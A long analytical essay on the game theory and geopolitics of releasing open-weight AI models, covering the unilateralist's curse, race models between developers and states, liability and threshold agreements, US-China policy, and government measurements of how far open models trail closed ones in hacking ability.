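Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, assume that everyone who could act wants only what is best for the world. If we apply their setup to AI models, releasing a model has a true value V, which is negative if the release does more harm than good. Nobody knows V, so each developer makes its own estimate, equal to V plus a random error that averages zero, and releases the model if the estimate is above zero.

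Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. A developer holds back from a harmful release if its error is no larger than −V, which has probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N developers hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. Therefore:

chance that someone releases = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the release is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, so V = −1. Then F(1) = 0.841, and a single developer publishes by mistake 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that all hold back is 0.841^5 = 0.42, so someone publishes 58% of the time. With ten, someone publishes 82% of the time.

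| True value of the release | 1 developer | 2 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 52% | 84% | 97% |
| −1 | 16% | 29% | 58% | 82% |
| −2 | 2% | 4% | 11% | 21% |

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased, but the group still errs because the developer with the highest estimate decides, and the highest of several honest estimates tends to be too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and overpays.

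Very harmful releases are easier to recognize, so the curse does the most damage when the harm is moderate. With five developers, the expected loss (the harm times the chance of release) is 0.42 in the first row, 0.58 in the second and 0.22 in the third. If better testing halved developers' typical error, the chance that at least one of the five publishes the release in the second row would fall from 58% to 11%, the same as in the third row.

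The formula probably overstates the problem for AI developers, whose errors are likely to overlap because they run many of the same tests and read the same research. If half of the variance in their errors were common to all of them, the 58% would fall to 41%. But shared errors are harder to correct, because developers can't find them by comparing their assessments.

### Voting, deferring and allowing for the curse

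Bostrom and colleagues propose that a group can avoid the curse by sharing evidence, letting a majority or an existing institution decide, or having each member require a higher estimate before acting. The table applies their assumptions to five developers and shows how often each rule leads to a harmful release (V = −1) and to a beneficial one (V = 1).

| Rule | Harmful model released | Beneficial model released |
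|---|---|---|
| Each developer follows its own estimate | 58% | nearly 100% |
| One developer, chosen arbitrarily, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Each publishes only if its estimate exceeds 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All pool their estimates and follow the average | 1% | 99% |

The third rule needs no communication. A developer's decision matters only if nobody else publishes, so it should estimate the release's value assuming that everyone else judged it harmful. That value depends on the number of developers and on how common harmful releases are. Assuming that true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues find that the best threshold for publishing is 0.54 for two agents and about 1 for four. The same method gives about 1.13 for five.

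In theory, pooling evidence works best, but some evidence is too dangerous to share, such as the details of how a model helps to design a pathogen. Voting requires the losers to comply. If only developers able to publish can vote, it also excludes those who chose not to build the capability because they thought it harmful, along with everyone who would suffer from misuse.

Deferring to the law works within a country, but the unilateralist's curse returns between countries, because the country with the most favorable view of release is the most likely to permit it. Scientists have sometimes held back without a law. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until a conference settled on guidelines the next year. Those researchers formed a small professional community, which is less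 true of AI developers, who work in competing companies and countries.

A simple majority may also be the wrong standard. Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, considered geoengineering, which is so cheap that one state could impose its effects on all the others. He proposed a supermajority vote because acting wrongly and failing to act may do unequal harm. Weitzman (2015) acknowledged that his result depends on very strong assumptions. The idea suits open weights because a mistaken release is irreversible, while a model withheld by mistake can still be released.

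### Objections to the curse

One objection is that careful developers would allow for the curse on their own. Suppose that harmful and beneficial models are equally common, with equal stakes, and that each of five developers gets a private signal that is right 75% of the time. The choice of a developer with a favorable signal matters only if the other four hold back. If those four are following their signals, all of their signals were unfavorable, and the chance that the model is beneficial is only about 4%, so the developer should hold back too.

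But if all five reason this way and never publish, a developer learns nothing from the others not publishing, and it should trust its own signal. So neither always following the signal nor never publishing is an equilibrium. In the equilibrium where all five behave alike, each developer publishes about three times in seven when its signal is favorable. Harmful models then become public 43% of the time, compared with 76% if every developer follows its signal. The rate stays close to 43% however many developers join.

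So rational developers would escape the worst of the curse, but they would still do worse than a group that lets one arbitrary member decide (25%) or one that votes (10%). Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations in practice.

Another objection is that some unilateral acts in history did good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that conformity and the punishment of dissenters already suppress too much independent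 action. It advises people who oppose an action to argue from its specific harms rather than from the curse.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference, which may since have declined. This reply is fairly convincing for open models. Tubman and Ellsberg acted against their own interests, while a company may profit from publishing a model. About half of the models in RedMonk's count are open in some way, so the industry doesn't seem too deferential.

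Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions usually contain the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule can pass it on despite doubts, because later trials will look for side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of extreme harm, and he says future AI fits all three. He suggests that small companies need to worry less than large ones, because regulators can more easily act against a small company's products later. That reasoning fails for model weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published.

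A few people can also block a release for everyone else. If a release needed the consent of all five developers, the same formula would apply in reverse, and a beneficial model with V = 1 would be blocked 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same problem, citing the United Nations Security Council as an example. The 2013 version also warns that teaching a group to act together strengthens groups that are already powerful. A vote among leading AI companies would have this fault, because most of them earn money from keeping their models closed.

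### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Developers often defend a release by saying that a rival would soon have published something similar. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of argument in a 1975 paper. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), course notes on that paper, gives the example of a scientist who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory because someone else would otherwise take it.

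The argument depends on how likely the rival is to release. In the example with five developers and V = −1, at least one of the other four publishes about half the time, so a developer that knows the release is harmful would prevent about half of the expected harm by holding back. With nine other developers, it would still prevent 21%. Even a rival that is certain to publish may do so a year later, so holding back can still delay the release, by an amount that depends on the substitution rate.

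Glover also discusses harms to which many people each contribute a little. In one example, a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred plates. No villager notices any single theft, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a full lunch's worth of harm. By this reasoning, a developer whose model adds a tenth of a dangerous capability is responsible for about a tenth of the harm, even if its release alone made no noticeable difference.

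The argument can also be self-fulfilling. If each of five developers expects another to publish, all five may do so, even though none wanted the capability to be public. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes similar reasoning about developing models rather than publishing them. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it revised that policy, mainly on the grounds that total risk depends on what all leading developers do. The company said that if only one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). This is a good reason to make a promise conditional on what rivals do, but a weaker reason to make no promise.

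### Two games with the same words

Two developers who both say "we would hold back if they did" may be in very different situations. Each cell in the tables below gives developer A's payoff and then developer B's. The payoffs include profit and whatever weight a developer gives to harm.

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each developer prefers to hold back if the other does:

| | B holds back | B releases |
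|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each prefers to release whatever the other does:

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in whether a developer does better by holding back or by releasing when the other holds back. The assurance game has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both release. The prisoner's dilemma has only the second, though both developers would prefer the first. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) explains that players defect out of fear in a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game, and out of both fear and greed in a prisoner's dilemma.

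Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general rule for games like these. They wrote about investment in safety, but the rule works equally well for release. If p is the probability that the other developer holds back, then holding back pays when:

p × (both hold back) + (1 − p) × (only you hold back) > p × (only you release) + (1 − p) × (both release)

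In the assurance game this becomes 4p + (1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 1/2, so a developer does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back too. In the prisoner's dilemma no value of p is high enough.

Assurance becomes harder as the number of developers grows. If any single release has the effect that B's has here, a developer with nine rivals must be at least 50% sure that all nine will hold back before it does the same. If the rivals decide independently and are equally likely to hold back, that probability must be at least about 93% for each of them.

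Some situations fit neither table. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 if both act unsafely and 1 if both act safely, so in any one round both do better if both are unsafe. Mutual safety becomes better for them only when the maximum risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%. Two developers who both profit from publishing may likewise have no reason to want an agreement, even if people outside the game need one.

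The tables also give both developers the same payoffs, but developers' incentives can differ. In the three-lab race example built on the model by Mladenovic and colleagues, the leader stays closed and the weakest lab opens its model anyway. Because the leader is already closed, its promise to stay closed would not give the weakest lab a new reason to do the same. Someone would have to pay or penalize that lab to prevent the release.

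### What an agreement would change

In the assurance game, a verified agreement only has to make each developer confident that the other is complying. Inspectors could confirm that a rival has no release planned and protects its weights against theft. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that B is holding back isn't enough, because A still earns 4 by publishing and 3 by complying, so the agreement also needs a consequence for breaking it.

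If A breaks the agreement by publishing its model, B can publish too. Suppose A earns at a rate of 4 until B responds and 2 afterwards. Breaking the agreement is then worthwhile only if B takes more than half of the model's commercial life to respond. The threat is credible because B gets 2 by publishing and only 1 by staying closed. B will also know at once that a model has become public, although it may not know who is responsible if someone leaks the weights anonymously. The threat protects the public only if it deters A, because B's response cannot undo A's release.

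An agreement to pause AI development can hold without perfect verification. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two governments that agree to a pause but could each secretly continue. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1.0 if it cheats and the other finds out in time and resumes development. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to remove the gain from cheating, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5. Each side must also find the monitoring worth its cost. Racing by both sides is still an equilibrium, so a workable agreement may fail if neither expects the other to keep it.

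### What liability would change

Suppose a developer expects to pay L in damages if it publishes. In the assurance game, even a small L helps, because each developer can be less confident that its rival will hold back and still choose to hold back itself. With L = 0.5, a developer holds back if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival will. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same L doesn't change the developers' choices, since publishing alone still earns 3.5, compared with 3 if both hold back. Once L exceeds 1, holding back is the better choice in both games, whatever the other developer does.

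This assumes that each developer pays the full damages. If two developers both publish and a court splits the damages between them, an L of 1.5 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A developer that publishes alone then earns 2.5, less than the 3 it earns if both hold back. But if the other publishes, a developer earns 1.25 by publishing too and only 1 by holding back. The same happens if courts accept that the harm would have occurred anyway. This defense would weaken liability most when several developers are ready to publish.

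It is also hard to make developers pay. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody has settled who is accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose. Askell and colleagues add that a very large harm may exceed what a company or its insurer can cover, which caps L where a high value matters most.

### What a common capability threshold would change

Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation suffers when it is unclear whether a company has broken an agreement. A common threshold defines what counts as a breach. For example, developers might agree not to publish any model that scores above a given level on a test of biological or hacking skill. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a graded version, in which how openly a model is released depends on demonstrated safety and on the risks in context.

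In the assurance game, a clear line may be enough for both developers to hold back, because neither can mistake the other's permitted release for a breach. In the prisoner's dilemma, the line doesn't change the payoffs, so it has to be enforced with a penalty. Developers would also have a reason to choose tests on which their models score just below the line.

A threshold also reduces the unilateralist's curse, because one collective judgment about where the danger begins replaces many private ones. But if each developer tests its own model, the same problem arises, because the developer whose test most underestimates the danger releases its model. An independent body that tests every model would avoid this.

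Developers outside the agreement pose a further problem, because once one of them publishes a model above the line, members that hold back lose business and protect the public very little. Members will probably want a clause that frees them to publish when an adequate substitute is available. It is easier to check that someone else has released a substitute than to check a prediction that someone will. But the clause also means that the outsider most willing to publish sets the limit for everyone.

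All these remedies are meant to produce mutual restraint among developers, which isn't always good for everyone else. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, in which sellers would all be better off keeping prices high, but customers gain when sellers fail to cooperate. Open models hold down the prices of closed ones, so an agreement among developers not to publish could protect their profits as well as the public. A threshold limited to specific dangerous capabilities would leave most of that competition in place.

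## Models of competition between states

A government can impose a threshold or a liability rule on developers within its borders, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China. Each country also cares about its position relative to the other, and openly releasing a leading AI model gives up part of a lead. Game-theoretic models of races between states are mostly about how cautious the leader can be without losing its lead.

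### Openness and the leader's margin

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, examined how openness, meaning the prompt publication of code and research ideas, would affect the final stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front.

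This delays the leader. If making a system safe takes six months after everything else is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do the work and still finish first, but one with a three-month lead has to skip the work or lose the lead. Raschka found that the best open-weight model trailed closed ones by 93 days, which is too short for such a pause. Bostrom sees the same difficulty with any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

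A close race also makes it harder for one company or small group to monopolize the benefits of AI. However, many independent powers may struggle to coordinate, which would be dangerous if a technology such as engineered pathogens turned out to be cheap to use and very expensive to defend against. Bostrom tentatively judged that the closer race would increase the risk to humanity's long-term survival, but thought that a person who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably prefer it, since more of them would share in the gains.

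His advice depends on what a developer opens:

| What a developer opens | Main effect | Bostrom's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Rivals can be careful at less cost | Good, if it reveals little else |
| Algorithms and code | Rivals catch up | Useful early, dangerous near the end |
| Information about capabilities | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder | Mixed |
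| Goals and governance | Rivals have less to fear from losing | Generally good |

Publishing a model's weights gives rivals a finished capability and shows them how strong it is, but it also lets outside researchers test the model for safety. Bostrom thought outsiders might help safety more than performance, because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about how well a system works. However, a developer can get much of that benefit without helping its rivals catch up if it publishes a safety method but not the weights.

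Bostrom also considered a policy of starting open and closing later. Early openness would do little harm, since most ideas would have spread anyway by the time they became dangerous. But if a developer can close whenever it likes, its promise to share is not convincing.

### A race in which caution slows a team down

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the leader's problem into a game. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Then:

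score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

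The table gives the probability of disaster in equilibrium, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger because a team bears the risk of its own carelessness only if it wins, and each team's chance of winning falls as more compete. Hostility between teams raises the danger because it makes losing worse. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also raises it, because a team that learns it is weak has little chance unless it cuts corners, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead.

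However, when hostility is moderate and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42% if they know everyone's capability and 56% if they know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

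### What publishing weights changes in this race

Publishing weights can change all of these quantities. It may add teams, because a newcomer can start from a capable model, but only teams with enough computing power to train it further will compete at the frontier. Rivals also learn more about the publisher's capability, though this effect is probably smaller, since they can test a hosted model too and a developer can keep a stronger model in reserve.

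An open release probably has its largest effect on the capability gap between teams. If it raised every team's capability by the same amount, nothing would change, because only differences in score matter. But a leader's release helps followers more than it helps the leader, so it narrows the gap.

The case in which teams know everyone's capability shows what a smaller lead costs. Let Δ (delta) be the leader's advantage over the second team, and let the leader choose safety s. The second team can win only by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). It therefore stays out as long as:

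s ≤ Δ / e

With a lead of 0.6 and hostility of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader publishes its model and its lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Hostility would have to fall to a third to bring the chance back to 40%. That could happen if the loser expected to use the winner's AI, which is why a believable promise to share matters so much to Bostrom.

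A release by a team that is behind doesn't directly shrink the leader's margin. The game doesn't model misuse, because only the winner can cause a disaster.

### When nobody can get ahead

A newer model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a risk of catastrophe that everyone shares. In the main example, three racing laboratories reach AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The 75% is an assumption, not an estimate of the real risk.

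Gan compares how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory accepts it:

required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning (7.5% a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). For three laboratories, the required reduction is about 8.3%. If they decided together, they would accept a one-month delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

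If every laboratory immediately publishes every discovery about capabilities, they all work from the same frontier and none can win by being faster. Each laboratory's research also changes the timing and the risk for all of them in the same proportion, so no laboratory has a reason to ignore the risk to others. The required reduction falls to 0.25%, and the laboratories slow down as if they had agreed to.

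The two models disagree because they treat a small lead differently. In the game by Armstrong and colleagues, evenly matched teams can still win by cutting corners, whereas Gan's result requires enough openness to make such a win impossible. Publishing finished weights provides much less openness than that, since developers keep their research private and usually release the weights after a delay. In Gan's formula, a three-month head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 1.25, and a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5.

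Gan also leaves out foreign rivals. If one country published everything and the other published nothing, the publisher could never get ahead but its rival could. The result would apply to two states only if both published everything and each could check that the other had no secret program. The result therefore supports a very demanding agreement, but gives little support to releasing weights as developers do now.

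### Two countries choosing how fast to go

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, models the race as a game between two countries that each choose whether to accelerate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most of the thinking that economies and armies need. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

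A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c

With invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the first part is 2. If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is, as in the assurance game between developers.

The game does not include publication, but its effects are easy to add. If the winner had to publish its AI, the loser would get more. Suppose the winner's payoff A became 9 and the loser's payoff B became 6. The gain from speed would fall to 0.75, less than the cost of 1, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. But the winner would get 9 by keeping a promise to publish and 10 by breaking it, so the other country would have little reason to believe the promise without an enforceable treaty.

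Publishing models during the race would change x instead. If the faster country kept publishing its advances, the slower one would stay close, and neither would gain much from speed. If the faster country stopped publishing before the end, speed would still decide the winner. If misuse of published models does the same harm at either speed, it lowers both countries' payoffs without changing which speed they choose. A release policy could therefore slow the race and still leave the world worse off.

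Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds in which countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. With c = 1 and a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, caution is stable if both countries commit to one speed for the whole race and a careful country earns at least 0.11 more per round than it would by accelerating. Wide adoption of published models might supply that extra income, but only if countries don't have to rush their releases to get it.

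### Why a smaller gap can help an agreement

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when two states would pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost everything. In the model, each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. The choice depends on the gap between the states, how much better it is to win than to lose, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad it would be to lose control of the AI.

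The table shows how large that cost must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, before a state chooses to pause. It uses the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty. A state with a clear lead has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| State | Clear lead | No lead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | Always pauses | 1.6 |
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | 3.6 | 1.6 |
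| Leader, if the laggard races | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Laggard, if the leader races | 16.4 | 8.9 |

Suppose both states put the cost at 2. With a clear lead, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. With no lead, a pause by both is stable, but so is a race by both. Open release isn't a choice in this model either, but a release that closed the gap would move the states from the first situation to the second. They could then agree to a pause that neither would want to break, but the leader could no longer safely pause alone.

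Release could also reduce the winner's advantage, because the loser could use a copy of the winner's AI. Halving that advantage lowers the 1.6 in the table to 0.3. This effect depends on a state publishing its most powerful system, which is much less likely than publishing the weaker models it needs least.

The result gives some support to an argument in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin 2026). Hedlin thinks the United States and China would find it easier to agree on safety standards for open-weight models if both had advanced ones, since each would give up something comparable. An American proposal might otherwise look like an attempt to weaken China's industry. But if the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, equal strength alone won't stop either from breaking the agreement.

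### Why a state that is behind gains from publishing

A trailing state, like a trailing company, gives the leader little when it publishes its models. A state short of advanced chips has another reason to publish, because customers who download its models run them on their own chips.

Suppose that foreign customers want 100 units of AI use, and that a country earns 1 from each unit it hosts. The lagging country has enough chips to host only 10 units, so it would earn 10 by keeping its model closed. If it publishes the model, foreigners run 40 units themselves, and it earns 0.3 from each through later sales, influence over technical standards and improvements made by outsiders. It therefore publishes, because it earns 12 instead of 10. A leader that can host 80 units keeps its model closed, because it would earn 80 from hosting and at most 30 by publishing.

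Chip controls can therefore encourage publication. If the lagging country could rent enough foreign chips to host 15 units, it would do better to sell access to its model than to publish it. Without those chips it can host only 10 units, so it publishes. The controls also make its future models harder to train, so they may lead to more open models but weaker ones.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found some evidence of this reaction. They counted how often developers copied open software projects for language models in order to work on them. Around major American policy changes, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. These figures show increased use of open software, but they don't show that companies published weights because of the controls. China's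 government had also promoted open collaboration in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, before the chip controls of October 2022, so the controls probably strengthened an existing policy.

Jin and colleagues also found that the best versions adapted by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size. The advantage was largest for small models. A country that publishes its models gets these improvements without paying for them, but its rivals can download them too.

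### American and Chinese policy

The United States promotes open models while trying to keep advanced chips from China. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, and the Department of Energy has since started an initiative to build them for science. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the Commerce Department announced a rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from remotely using AI chips in data centers in other countries.

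Open release and chip controls are compatible. If algorithms and models are public, computing power decides who leads, as Bostrom pointed out, and Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts about 75% of the world's computing capacity. In the game by Armstrong and colleagues, chip controls would also widen the leader's lead, which would let it be more cautious. But that benefit disappears if the controls raise hostility in the same proportion as the lead, and the leader may use the wider lead to move faster instead.

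China also encourages open release while regulating AI services at home. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt organizations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. A company can therefore publish weights for foreigners to use while the government supervises the chatbots that most Chinese people use. Jin and colleagues report that President Xi Jinping called for open-source development and sharing at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026.

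American politicians increasingly see China's open-weight releases as a threat. In a report dated November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China called open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. The committees' two Republican chairs compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap and worked well, but Congress later had to pay $5 billion to remove it. They also cited researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a combination of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

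The committee chairs want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also propose a national program to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to the outputs of leading closed models for training. The government had already barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies in October. Cursor, an American coding tool whose model was built on one from Moonshot, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

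The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines doesn't need the developer to maintain them. Replacing a model may take months of work, but it doesn't involve changing equipment on cell towers. The chairs are more convincing when they say that companies can rename and adapt a model until nobody knows where it came from. A hidden flaw would then be hard to trace.

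The race models suggest a different worry, that China may stop publishing its AI models when it catches up or can host more itself, because a state publishes when it is behind or short of chips. The House committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

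Neither government has agreed to slow AI development. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race.

### Countries that import their models

Most countries cannot train a leading model, so they depend on decisions made in Washington and Beijing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how suddenly they can lose access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Foreign customers got Fable back on July 1. French president Emmanuel Macron warned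 that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

No government can do this to weights that someone has already downloaded. Even the US rule issued in January 2025 to control exports of model weights covered only closed models, and the next administration rescinded it before its main requirements took effect.

A country can benefit from open-weight models without using one every day. Suppose that losing access to a hosted model would cost a country 250, and that keeping an open-weight model as a backup would cut the loss to 50. If the backup costs 10 a year, it is worth having whenever the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 5%. After the events of June, that is a low threshold for a hospital system or a power grid.

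The protection fades, however, if the publisher stops releasing new versions, because the old copy falls further behind what attackers and competitors use. Once the backup would save only 100 instead of 200, it is worth its cost only if the chance of a cutoff is above 10%. A supplier of open weights therefore has power that takes effect more slowly than that of a supplier of hosted access. It can't turn off copies people already have, but it can withhold the next version or attach conditions to it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China might do so if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

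A country also needs chips to run the weights, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for leading AI. A government that runs a Chinese model on American chips depends on both countries, though it is less exposed to a sudden decision by either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models would leave such countries worse off, because they would rely more on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers not bound by Western rules.

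Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes a trade-off between a country's control over its AI and its participation in international networks. Open weights soften this trade-off by giving a country control over its copy of a foreign model, though not the ability to make the next one. The paper recommends that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, keep open-weight models as a hedge and pool resources with their neighbors. Satellite navigation is a precedent for what happens without credible guarantees. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on systems of their own.

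## Measurements and experiments on how dangerous capability spreads

An open-weight backup loses value as it falls behind newer models, and withholding a model protects people only until attackers can get a comparable one elsewhere. Both effects depend on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Government institutes and private companies now measure that speed, mostly for hacking ability. They also test how much a model adds to what an attacker can do, and whether its safeguards still work once anyone can change the weights.

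### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The fullest public measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It used two kinds of test.

One test was a set of 70 short tasks, each of which needs a particular skill, such as breaking a cipher or finding a flaw in a website. A technically minded novice could typically solve 18 of them, while 25 suit people with one to three years' experience in security, 19 suit people with three to ten years, and 8 need more. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs.

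GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels of the short tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025.

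AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so they probably underestimated those models' abilities slightly. The lag applies only to hacking.

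AISI also warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large gains in April. At first, it looked doubtful that they would. In July, AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the best American models at 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code, the most serious result. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

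Then in August Z.ai released GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that CAISI estimated the model was about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of hacking tests. An open-weight model had caught up with the April jump only weeks after a test suggested that this was far off. A measured lag can therefore be badly out of date a month later.

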